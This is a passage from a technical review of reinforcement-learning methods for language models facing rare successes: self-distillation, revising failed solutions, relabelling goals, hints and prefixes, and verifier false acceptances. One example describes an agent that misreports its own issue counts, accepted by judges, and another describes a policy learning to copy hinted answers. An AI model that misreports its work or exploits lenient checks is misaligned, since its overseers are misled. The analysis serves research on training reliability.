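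Self-distillation turns a similar comparison into a training target. The same model acts as both a student and a teacher. The student attempts the problem without help, whereas in a guided rollout the prompt includes help from the start. The teacher sees the problem and feedback on the student's attempt. It goes through that attempt and calculates which token it would have chosen at each position, rather than writing a new solution.

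Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO. For a problem $x$, an attempt $y$ and feedback $f$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\Big).$$

The first distribution is the student's and the second is the teacher's. The update treats the teacher's distribution as fixed, so the student moves towards the teacher and not the reverse. This is equivalent to a policy gradient in which each possible next token $v$ has its own advantage:

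$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

In one example, the user asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to $n$. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is that the list shouldn't include $n$. Suppose that after `range(1, n` the student gives a 90% probability to `+ 1` and 10% to the closing bracket, while the teacher gives 20% and 80%. The advantages are then about −1.5 for `+ 1` and +2.1 for the bracket. Most other tokens get an advantage near zero because the teacher and student give them similar probabilities. Training makes the bracket more likely even though no attempt used it there, which GRPO can't do directly.

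The feedback can be any text. Hübotter and colleagues use error messages and failed tests, along with any correct solution the model found in the same group. *MulFeRL* (2026) includes a version in which GPT-4o writes a critique, and *DemoPSD* (2026) describes one in which the teacher sees a reference answer or a verified solution.

With critiques like those in *MulFeRL*, a different and possibly stronger model provides part of the judgement, so the student isn't learning only from itself.

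On 131 competitive programming questions from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. Both methods were evaluated on the same questions used for training, so these results don't measure transfer to new questions. Half of the tests used for the final check had also provided feedback during training.

### When no attempt succeeds

SDPO can learn from a group in which every attempt failed if the verifier returns error messages, because the teacher's predictions can still differ from the student's and produce an update. If the verifier only reports failure, SDPO relies on correct solutions from the same group to inform the teacher, and such a group has none.

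Hübotter and colleagues compared different kinds of feedback on the same programming questions.

| What the teacher sees besides the question | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy by step 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Program output, such as errors | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct solution from the group | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

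Only the first kind is available when every attempt fails. It improved the model considerably, but no more than GRPO did over a slightly longer run. Showing the teacher the failed attempt worsened the results because the teacher tended to repeat it.

A second experiment tests learning before the first success. Hübotter and colleagues chose questions on which the model's pass@64 was below 3%, or a success rate below about 0.05% per attempt. The model attempted a single question, received the error messages, updated its parameters with SDPO and tried again. It was as likely to find a solution as repeated sampling with three times as many attempts. Every reward before the first success is zero, so the improvement must come from the error messages. A threefold reduction is useful but small, given that such questions can require thousands of attempts.

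When every attempt in a group fails, the rewards can't correct the teacher's errors. SDPO's advantages reflect the teacher's predictions, and following them doesn't necessarily raise the success rate. This matters most for weak models, which make poor use of feedback. SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and a mixture of the two did better than SDPO alone on Qwen3-0.6B. Training was also unstable when the teacher was always the latest copy of the student. Accuracy peaked at 36.1% before training diverged, compared with 50.6% when Hübotter and colleagues kept the teacher close to the initial model.

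Giving the teacher the correct answer can make the student model worse. Guo and colleagues tried this on the problems their models had failed in all 32 attempts, and both models finished below their starting accuracy. They attribute this to hindsight bias. A teacher that already knows the answer doesn't have to work it out, so its preferences may not show the student how to reach it. The answer also doesn't identify the step that went wrong.

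### Revising a failed solution

LatentRevise, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, uses the correct answer to alter the failed reasoning itself. It takes the first 80% of a failed rollout and replaces each token with its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. These numbers can change gradually, whereas a token can only be swapped for another. The model's parameters stay fixed while the method adjusts the embeddings $E$ to minimise

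$$\log P(c \mid x, E) \;-\; \alpha \log P(y^* \mid x, E) \;-\; \beta \log P(r \mid x, E).$$

The first term makes the original failed ending $c$ less likely. The second makes the correct answer $y^*$ more likely after a fixed phrase that introduces the final answer. The third keeps the original reasoning $r$ likely, so that the result still resembles ordinary text.

Without further limits, the embeddings could encode the answer in a form that corresponds to no words. Each step therefore finds the token in the whole vocabulary that would reduce the loss most, and moves an embedding a short way towards that token's embedding. After ten steps, the model writes a new ending from the altered reasoning. If the new answer is correct, the method converts the embeddings back to their closest tokens and keeps the full solution as training data.

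With the published step sizes, each position still has about two-thirds of its weight on the original token after ten steps, so much of the failed reasoning probably remains after the conversion. The training example would then be a mistaken start followed by a correction. This fits the new endings Guo and colleagues saw, which were longer and often included phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider".

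The method found a correct solution for about 40% of the problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had failed 32 times, and discarded the rest. Ordinary sampling would also have solved some of these problems with more tries, but the share solved within eight tries rose sharply over the ten steps, so luck can't explain the whole result. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks after training each model only on the problems it had failed.

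| Training | 1.5B model, one attempt | 1.5B model, 32 attempts | 8B model, one attempt | 8B model, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 46.7% | 18.2% | 64.4% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 17.7% | 50.7% | 21.0% | 58.9% |
| Self-distillation with the answer | 7.1% | 40.4% | 16.1% | 60.4% |
| Imitation of revised solutions | 17.6% | 50.5% | 21.3% | 64.5% |
| GRPO with revised solutions | 18.1% | 53.5% | 22.6% | 65.1% |

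Adding revised solutions to GRPO gave the best results in every column. The gain over GRPO with larger groups is small for a single attempt, and three of the four benchmarks have 40 questions or fewer. Revision was faster, however, taking 7.2 hours for the smaller model compared with 9.6 hours for GRPO with groups of 16.

Without the limit on the embeddings, the smaller model's single-attempt accuracy fell to 3.8%, far below where it started. Even with the limit, the altered reasoning contains information from the correct answer, and the verifier checks only the final result, so a revised solution can reach the right answer without a valid argument.

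### What a failure can teach

Relabelling works best when failed attempts achieve something worth learning. If a model fails to prove a difficult theorem in Lean, the software can identify any smaller statements that the model did prove, so accurate relabelling is easy. But those statements may be as trivial as $n + 0 = n$. By the calculation in the previous section, training on them helps with the theorem only if learning to prove them and learning to prove the theorem require similar changes to the model.

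Achieved goals also tend to be easier than the intended ones. In one *AgentHER* example, the user wants a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that has a vegan menu and is open after 9 pm on Sundays. The agent finds none, and the new request is for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. It omits the conditions the agent couldn't satisfy. If relabelling always omits such conditions, the model gets no practice with the hardest part of a request.

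The evidence on variety is more encouraging. Ding sorted requests into 18 types and found that the relabelled requests covered 14, while those from successful runs covered 11. But covering more types doesn't make the requests harder. Repeating the process with the improved model also brought diminishing returns, with success rates of 26.5%, 27.9% and 28.2% over three rounds. The share of failures that the method could relabel fell each time.

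Even accurate labels can produce misleading data. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *GCHR* that hindsight replay can bias training, and that imitating relabelled attempts ties a policy to its past behaviour. One source of bias is luck. Suppose an agent can book a ticket through a reliable website that works 90% of the time or an unreliable one that works 10% of the time, and it tries the unreliable one nine times as often. Both sites produce the same number of successful bookings. If relabelling turns the failed bookings into successes at other tasks, a model that imitates the data learns to choose the two sites equally often when asked to book a ticket.

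The relabeller also has to correctly judge what happened. Three human annotators examined a sample of *AgentHER*'s accepted WebArena examples and found 97.1% of them valid. Without the confidence threshold, 15% of the accepted examples were invalid. But 38.7% of the examples the threshold rejected were valid too.

One published example shows how an error can get through. The user wanted a list of a software project's open issues that had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues and identified 8 with recent updates, but it reported that there were 8 open issues and none were out of date. By its own counts, 3 were. The new request asks for all the open issues, and both judges accepted it, although the agent's final report counted only 8 of the 11.

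Running the new task is a stronger check than asking a judge. Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, have the agent attempt each rewritten task from scratch, and about half of the original failures lead to a pass. They use these runs to write instructions that the agent can look up later, and don't change the model's parameters. This check still needs a reliable way to mark the new attempt, so changing the goal doesn't remove the difficulty for work that an overseer can't judge.

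## Guiding attempts with partial solutions and hints

Unlike relabelling, which changes the goal of a failed attempt, guidance keeps the original goal and makes it easier to reach by adding a hint or the start of a solution to the prompt during training. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts from scratch, but 30% of the time when given the first quarter of a solution. A group of eight guided rollouts then contains both successes and failures 94% of the time, while a group of eight ordinary rollouts contains a success less than 0.1% of the time.

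Partial solutions and hints need a source, such as a human solution, another model or an earlier lucky success. The model won't have this help when people use it, so what it learns must also work on the original prompt.

### Learning backwards from the end

In 2018, Tim Salimans and Richard Chen trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge from a single recording of a person playing it. The agent started near the end of the recording, where it needed only a few good moves to get a reward. Once it could match the recorded score from there, they moved the starting point a little earlier, and repeated this until the agent started from the beginning.

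The combination lock shows how much partial solutions can shorten the search. Take a lock with 20 dials of ten digits each. If someone sets the first 19 dials correctly, the learner needs at most ten tries to find the last digit. If someone then sets only the first 18, the learner needs at most ten more tries, because it already knows the last digit and only has to search dial 19. Working back through all the dials takes at most 200 tries, compared with $5 \times 10^{19}$ for an even chance of opening the lock from scratch. For $N$ dials with $k$ digits each, the search shrinks from about $k^N$ tries to $kN$, just as it would if the lock clicked after each correct digit.

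The lock example overstates the benefit of learning backwards, because anyone who can set the first 19 dials knows most of the combination, and the learner could simply copy it. Learning backwards is worthwhile when copying works badly, as it often does when a language model imitates human solutions.

STaR, a method from 2022, brought a related idea to language models. When the model got a question wrong, STaR showed it the correct answer and had it write reasoning that led to it. The model then trained on that reasoning as if it had never seen the answer.

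### Continuing a human solution

Qu and colleagues call their method Privileged On-Policy Exploration, or POPE. They tested it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with the same 256 hard problems as in their experiment with easy problems, using human solutions. It works as follows:

1. Cut the human solution at several evenly spaced points, which gives a set of prefixes of different lengths.
2. Show the base model the problem with each prefix, and ask it to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops.
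3. Keep the shortest prefix that leads to at least one correct answer. If none does, use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
4. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the problems, with the usual reward for a correct final answer.

The prefix is part of the prompt, so the update never trains the model to write it. Each problem keeps the same prefix throughout training. Longer prefixes would produce more successes, but they would leave less of the problem for the model to learn. The table compares POPE with two alternatives, training on the unguided problems alone and imitation. None of the tests included guidance.

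| Training | Hard set, one attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| The same mixture with POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |
| Imitating the full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
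| Imitating the prefix plus a successful continuation | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |

On the hard problems alone, guidance raised single-attempt accuracy by only two points. The gain was larger at 16 attempts, with about 25 more problems solved out of 256, but more than half the set remained unsolved. The model may lack the knowledge some of these problems require, and Qu and colleagues suggest that a prefix might not be enough in such cases.

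Guidance made the largest difference when the training set also included 1,000 easy problems. Without guidance, the easy problems almost eliminated progress on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute the recovery to reduced interference, since the model earns rewards on the hard problems from the start. Part of the recovery may also come from more attempts at the hard problems, because adding guided copies raises their share of the training set from a fifth to a third.

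### Imitating the solutions instead

A developer who has solutions could instead train the model to reproduce them. Imitation does not depend on the model's success rate, and a short supervised phase rescued training in experiments by Razin and colleagues. But in Qu and colleagues' comparison, imitating the full human solutions lowered AIME accuracy from the base model's 48.1% to 33.9%.

They blame the mismatch between how people write solutions and how the model reasons. Published solutions are short and leave out false starts, while the model works at length and checks its work. Training on the solutions for several passes made the model memorise them, which left little variety for later reinforcement learning. When training stopped early, the model couldn't write reliably in either style.

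Letting the model write its own ending after the human prefix reduced the damage but still did worse than plain reinforcement learning. The paper is inconsistent about whether its imitation results include a later phase of reinforcement learning, but it reports that adding this phase after the second kind of imitation solved almost no more hard problems than reinforcement learning from the base model.

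Imitation works better when the text looks like a model's reasoning. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on reasoning from a larger one. The smaller model then scored 60.0% on AIME 2025, although the two papers' test settings differ. They also got training data from problems the larger model failed to solve. A third model, with access to a human solution, checked the larger model's reasoning. When progress stalled, the third model cut the text back to the last useful step and inserted a hint, and the larger model continued from there. The hint started as a one-line goal and became more specific each time the larger model stalled again.

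The larger model often ignored these hints or stopped reasoning as soon as it reached one. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore rewrote each hint in the model's own style and, for the 200 tokens after it, blocked words such as "Wait" and "But" that the model used to change the subject. This produced complete solutions to 2,130 of 2,500 problems, 1,362 of them with hints. After they filtered out faulty examples, imitating these solutions gave an average accuracy of 64.4% on AIME 2024–2026, compared with 60.6% from imitating the larger model's unedited reasoning. The average mark on olympiad proofs was 1.15 out of 7, compared with 0.97.

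This approach has the clearest advantage on proofs, since it needs no checkable final answer and no verifier during training. The student doesn't have to succeed even once. But the method needs a judge that can recognise a correct step when given the solution, and a larger model that can use hints.

### Starting from the model's own rare successes

In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) took their prefixes from the model's own solutions. They started with 1,000 problems that Llama-3.1-8B, after some training in long reasoning, had failed 512 times, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They cut three prefixes from every solution, at random points between 40% and 80% of the way through. Their method, PrefixRL, trains on these 3,000 prefixed problems and the 1,000 originals together. As in POPE, the update ignores the tokens in the prefix.

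They prove two theorems about it. The first is that adding prefixed problems doesn't change which policies are best, provided that the prefixes come from correct solutions and that some policy the model could represent produces all those solutions with certainty. That policy earns the maximum reward on both the original and the prefixed problems, so any policy with the highest combined reward must also reach the maximum on both. The theorem doesn't cover how training reaches such a policy or what happens if training stops early.

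The second theorem concerns speed. For an idealised policy-gradient method that makes $T$ updates with $N$ completions each, the shortfall from the best possible reward is, with high probability, at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_0)}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(T|\mathcal{F}|)}{N}}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model, $\mu$ is the policy that produces the stored solutions, and $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate functions for estimating the value of a partial solution. If $\mu$ is the base model restricted to its successes, the KL divergence is $\log(1/p)$. This is 9.2 at $p = 10^{-4}$ and 13.8 at $p = 10^{-6}$, so a problem the base model solves 100 times less often needs only 1.5 times as many updates. Finding the first solution still takes about $1/p$ attempts, but the developer has to do this only once per problem, not at every update.

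That reading is generous, because the theorem literally assumes that $\mu$ gives each stored solution a probability of 1. The divergence is then the negative log-probability of that exact text, which would be about 1,400 for a 5,000-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 75%.

Setlur and colleagues also construct a case that works like the combination lock. In it, PrefixRL's average reward exceeds that of ordinary training by at least $1 - TN e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the length of the solution. With $H = 40$ and five million completions ($TN$), ordinary training would still get almost no reward, while PrefixRL would be close to perfect because it learns the last steps first.

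The strongest alternative tested was to imitate the stored solutions and then use reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy with half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions, and finished more than 45 percentage points higher. With Qwen3-4B, the final lead was 30 points. The Llama model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025. Imitation had made the model's choice of tokens much less varied, which probably limited what it could discover during reinforcement learning.

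The method is limited by its need for a first success, since some problems would take millions of attempts to solve once. One remedy is to use prefixes from a different model. Prefixes written by Qwen worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own.

### Training only on the prefixed problems

Setlur and colleagues also left the original problems out of training. They trained the model only with prefixes in a limited range of lengths, then tested it with prefixes of every length and with no prefix. Accuracy rose first near the lengths used in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually on the original problems, which they call back-generalisation. Back-generalisation was much slower when training used only very long prefixes, but gains on the original problems were measurable after 800 steps.

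The theorems don't predict this. In a model with separate parameters for every partial response, training on the second half of a solution wouldn't change how the model generates the first half. Back-generalisation depends on the model using the same parameters for both halves.

The model did more than absorb the contents of the prefixes. On one problem, over half of the prompts mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the responses did too. During training, the model used that theorem less and less and turned to Dirichlet's theorem, which had at first appeared in fewer than 2% of responses. Its attempts at the original problem changed in the same way.

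In a further test, they put a different problem and its full solution in the prompt. When the two problems were related, training raised accuracy within four attempts to 63% on the problem the model was practising and to 60% on the one in the prompt, which it had never practised. Ordinary training on the first problem alone reached 18%. Including an unrelated problem gave no such benefit. The test involved only three problems, but the results fit the earlier evidence that easier problems help when they share a method with the hard one.

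### How much help to give

Revealing more of the solution doesn't always help. *ADHint* (2025) varied the maximum share of the solution revealed during training and found that 20% worked best. With higher maximums, nearly every guided rollout succeeded, so the policy learned less that applied to the original problem.

Accuracy also tends to jump at a particular point in the solution. *KnowRL* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added longer and longer prefixes to training problems, and accuracy on most of them stayed flat until the prefix included one key piece. Setlur and colleagues saw the same pattern. The key piece alone might therefore be a better hint.

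Yu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 solve each problem and list the mathematical principles it had used, leaving out anything specific to that problem. They measured the model's accuracy with none of the roughly six principles per problem, with all of them, and with each one removed in turn. They discarded the principles whose removal raised accuracy most, then tried different combinations of the others that the model could do without.

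Testing combinations matters because the principles interact. In roughly half of the cases where removing each of several principles on its own helped, removing them all together did worse than removing just one. On the training problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 22.4% without hints, 26.9% with every principle, and 33.5% with the selected principles, an average of 3.6 per problem.

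After training with these hints, the model averaged 70.1% across eight benchmarks without hints, up from 60.5%, and about 74% with them. The share of training problems it failed in all eight unaided attempts fell from 41% to 13%. Much of this improvement may not be due to the hints, since JustRL, a simple training recipe for a model of the same size, averaged 68.6%.

### Training a model to write hints

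A fixed hint doesn't adapt to the model's current mistakes. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the model write its own hints from a reference solution. The hints have three levels of detail, and none may reveal the final answer. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HiLL, which instead trains a second model to write the hints.

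When all eight rollouts on a problem fail, the hint-writer sees the problem, one of the failures and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The main model attempts the problem eight times with each hint. A hint earns a reward for producing a mixture of successes and failures, but less if the successes depend heavily on the hint. The dependence, which Xia and colleagues call hint reliance, is

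$$\rho = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, h)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over correct guided rollouts $y$ for problem $x$ and hint $h$. If $q$ is the success rate with the hint, they show that

$$\rho = \log\frac{q}{p} + \mathrm{KL}\big(\text{correct responses with the hint} \,\big\|\, \text{correct responses without it}\big).$$

Since the divergence can't be negative, $p \ge q\,e^{-\rho}$. This bound describes the current model, before any training on the guided rollouts, though Xia and colleagues present it as a guarantee that success with a low-reliance hint transfers. Reliance can be low only when the problem isn't much harder without the hint. If a hint raises the success rate from 0.1% to 30%, for example, its reliance is at least $\log 300$, or about 5.7.

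In practice they divide reliance by the length of the response, which makes this part of the penalty tiny. Over 2,000 tokens, a reliance of 5.7 comes to 0.003 per token and lowers the hint's reward by about 1%. The penalty mostly discourages hints that change how the model reasons throughout the response.

The penalty made HiLL's hints shorter and less specific. For a geometry problem about a moving point, the 18-word hint was to describe the intersection with a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. Without the penalty, the hint was 108 words long and set up the equations.

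But a hint that reveals the answer may affect only a few tokens, so dividing by length can hide the leak. In another published example, the problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid. The answer is exactly 25, and HiLL's hint gives the result as "just above 25".

Across six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 44.2% when trained with HiLL, 42.7% with HiLL without the reliance penalty, and 41.1% with GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 24.6%, 23.7% and 21.9% respectively. Each HiLL training step took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step, so part of the gain over GRPO might disappear if both had the same computing budget.

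### Taking the help away gradually

Some developers reduce the help as training proceeds. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, describes a schedule in which the share of the reasoning shown to the model at step $t$ is

$$h_t = h_0\, e^{-\gamma\, t\, s},$$

where $h_0$ is the starting share, $s$ is the problem's initial pass rate and $\gamma$ sets the speed. With $\gamma = 0.1$, chosen here for illustration, the help halves every 14 steps on a problem that the model initially solves half the time. At a pass rate of 1% it halves every 693 steps. If the measured pass rate is exactly zero, the exponent is zero and the help never fades, however much the model improves.

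*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using recent results to decide how much of each reference solution to reveal. It divides the solution into segments and begins with none of them visible. If every attempt at a problem fails, the next round reveals one more segment. If any attempt succeeds, the next round hides a segment.

Such adjustments may not be necessary. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing the amount of help once, before training, with choosing it again at every step. The fixed choice did slightly better, averaging 31.7% on three benchmarks against 30.8%, and took less computation. POPE also worked with fixed prefixes.

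### Why help should matter once it is gone

Training on a guided prompt is a special case of training on an easier problem. It can raise the success rate on the original prompt much faster than unguided training, but only if improving on both prompts requires similar changes to the model. This is more likely for a guided version of the prompt than for an unrelated easy problem, but it isn't guaranteed.

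Agrawal and colleagues give an example in which guidance leads the policy to learn the wrong method. The policy can choose between a shortcut, which always works with the hint and never without it, and a sound method, which works, say, 20% of the time either way. Training on the guided prompt favours the shortcut because its average reward is 1 rather than 0.2, and the resulting policy always fails without the hint.

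Phan and colleagues produced this failure in a simulation. When they trained a policy with the full solution in view, including the final answer, its accuracy fell to 1%, no better than chance, once the solution was removed. They saw a milder version when training a real model on problems with images. Given full hints, the model quickly learned to copy the answer in a few tokens, and it did poorly without the hints.

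POPE gives the model a partial solution that stops well before the answer. Qu and colleagues suggest that this training helps with the original problem because the model learns to finish from a promising intermediate point. Without guidance, it then only has to reach a similar point by itself. In their account, models that reason at length make this easier because they often restate the given steps, question them and start again. A guided rollout therefore includes reasoning close to what the model might write unaided.

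They tested the explanation by changing one instruction to tell the model to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or referring to any part of the prefix. The model then solved more of the guided problems but fewer of the unguided ones. In one example they examined closely, the model trained with the original instruction reused ideas from the prefix in its unaided solution, while the model trained with the new one took a different, shallower approach.

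This is good evidence that success with guidance is a poor measure of what the model has learned. It is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the new instruction also made guided prompts look less like ordinary ones. Setlur and colleagues doubt that joining a learned ending to a separately discovered beginning explains everything. In their experiments, changes in strategy appeared in guided and unguided responses at the same time, which suggests that training changed representations the model uses for both kinds of prompt.

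### Correcting for the hint

Agrawal and colleagues tried to remove the reliance on transfer. They sample rollouts with guidance but update the policy's behaviour on the original prompt. To account for the difference, they weight each guided rollout by

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, h)},$$

which is small for a response that the model would rarely have written without the hint. Let $C$ be the set of correct responses. Among guided rollouts that succeed, a response $y$ has probability $\pi(y \mid x, h)/q$, so the average weight of a guided success is

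$$\sum_{y \in C} \frac{\pi(y \mid x, h)}{q} \cdot \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, h)} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{y \in C} \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{p}{q}.$$

The same calculation gives an average of $(1-p)/(1-q)$ for failures. With $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.3$, the numbers are as follows.

| Guided rollouts | Share of rollouts | Average weight | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 0.3 | 0.0033 | 0.001 |
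| Failures | 0.7 | 1.427 | 0.999 |

The hint makes successes 300 times as common, and the correction makes each one count, on average, a three-hundredth as much. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ again be the average score functions over successes and failures on the original prompt. With a baseline of $q$, the average update is

$$p(1-q)\,g^+ - q(1-p)\,g^- = p\,g^+,$$

because $g^- = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,g^+$. In the example, successes contribute $0.0007\,g^+$ and failures $0.0003\,g^+$. The total is $0.001\,g^+$, exactly the plain policy gradient without any guidance.

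An exact correction can still reduce noise, because about one in three guided rollouts succeeds instead of one in a thousand, although the benefit shrinks if the weights vary widely among successes. But the average update remains proportional to $p$. To make the average update much larger, a method has to depart from the exact correction, and it then depends on the model learning things from guided rollouts that are useful without the guidance.

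The method that Agrawal and colleagues tested also departs from the exact result, because it weights each token separately and clips the weights to limit their effect. If a total weight of 1/300 is spread evenly over 500 tokens, each token's weight is about 0.99, so a guided success keeps nearly all its credit. Removing the weights made training collapse, so even this mild correction had an effect.

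Phan and colleagues don't use such weights. When a guided response beats every unguided attempt at the same problem, they train the model to produce that response from the original prompt. This is closer to STaR than to a policy gradient, and the size of the update doesn't depend on $p$. They prove that, in a model with only two possible responses, learning time grows as $\log(1/p)$ instead of $1/p$ if strong hints work reasonably often. These are the same rates as in the earlier comparison of imitation with reinforcement learning.

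In their simulation, GRPO solved none of the new hard problems, while their method solved 99.5% after accepting an average of seven guided responses. A few responses were enough because the same difficult decisions recurred across problems. With Qwen2.5-3B, the method averaged 26.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.7% for GRPO.

### Where transfer failed

Agrawal and colleagues compared the methods on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They trained each model on MATH problems it had failed 64 times. BREAD, one of the alternatives, adds more of an expert solution whenever every attempt at a problem fails. The figures are single-attempt accuracy without guidance, and the benchmark figures are averages over three sets of competition and exam problems.

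| Method | Benchmarks, 7B | Benchmarks, 3B | Benchmarks, 1.5B | Hard training problems, 7B | Hard training problems, 3B | Hard training problems, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.8% | 23.5% | 17.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| PrefixRL | 28.4% | 23.4% | 16.4% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| BREAD | 29.5% | 22.7% | 17.5% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| POPE | 30.3% | 24.0% | 17.9% | 6.8% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
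| Weighted guidance | 31.7% | 25.2% | 19.4% | 6.2% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

With the largest model, all the guided methods beat GRPO on the benchmarks. With the two smaller models, PrefixRL and BREAD scored below GRPO, while POPE stayed slightly ahead. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that smaller models are worse at carrying over what they learn with guidance. Their results for the smaller models come from one run each, and some of the differences are only a tenth of a point, so the ranking could easily change.

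The last three columns complicate their conclusion. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PrefixRL and BREAD did worse than GRPO on the benchmarks but clearly better on the hard problems, so guided training improved performance on the same problems without guidance. Weighted guidance had the best benchmark average but barely improved on GRPO on the hard problems. This would follow from the derivation if the weights removed most of the credit for guided successes, but with the largest model, the same method did almost as well as POPE on the hard problems.

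No method improved the smallest model much on the hard problems, and its size may not be the only reason. Yu and colleagues' model, which has the same number of parameters, kept most of its improvement when they removed the hints. It had also learned to reason at length before their training began, which Qu and colleagues' explanation of transfer requires.

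## When the rare rewards are mistakes

Most of the experiments with hints, relabelling and easier problems used an overseer that could compare a number with a known answer. On harder tasks, overseers sometimes accept bad attempts, and these mistakes matter far more when good attempts are rare.

### How a 1% error rate becomes a 99% error rate

Suppose a policy makes a million attempts and gets 1 in 10,000 right. An overseer that rewards every correct attempt and 1% of wrong ones will reward 100 correct attempts and 9,999 wrong ones. About 99% of the attempts it rewards are wrong, even though it judges 99% of all attempts correctly.

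Let $f$ be the false-acceptance rate, the probability that the overseer accepts a wrong attempt, and let $t$ be the probability that it accepts a correct one. The share of rewards that go to correct work is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

More than half of the rewards are correct only if $p\,t > (1-p)\,f$. When successes are rare, the false-acceptance rate therefore has to be lower than the success rate. At $p = 0.0001$, making 90% of the rewards correct requires a false-acceptance rate of about 1 in 90,000.

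Published accuracy figures can hide this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, reports that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematics answer, they are right at least 99% of the time. Suppose the figure is exactly 99% on a test where half the answers are right and the checker accepts 90% of the right ones. The checker then accepts about 0.9% of the wrong answers. If the success rate were 0.0001 instead, only about 1% of the answers it accepted would be right.

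False rewards also make training look healthier. At this success rate, 99.84% of groups of 16 attempts earn no reward when marking is accurate. With 1% false acceptances, that figure drops to 85%, so a developer tracking it would think the problem had eased. But only about 1 in 94 rewarded groups contains a correct attempt.

### Random mistakes

Training can still go in the right direction if the mistakes are random. Every wrong response then has the same chance of an undeserved reward, so on average these rewards do not favour any of them. The average reward is $f + (t-f)\,p$, and its gradient is $(t-f)\,\nabla p$. In the example, the average update keeps 99% of its strength, but the noise grows, and the policy needs roughly 100 times as many rollouts before the update stands out from it.

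The sign of $t - f$ sets a threshold. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in a simplified model of GRPO the success rate follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt_{\text{train}}} \propto \frac{t-f}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the marks. This is the earlier equation for learning speed with an extra factor in front. If the overseer accepts correct work more often than wrong work, the policy eventually learns. If the two rates are equal it drifts, and if wrong work has the better chance, accuracy falls to zero.

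They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and corrupting the marks at random. The model's accuracy was about 12.8% before training.

| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | $t-f$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
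| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

At the starting accuracy, about 60% of the rewards in the second row would have gone to wrong programs, but the model still gained almost six points. The third and fourth rows have the same $t-f$, but false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain part of the difference. At this success rate, the formula gives updates about 2.3 times as large when the errors are all rejections.

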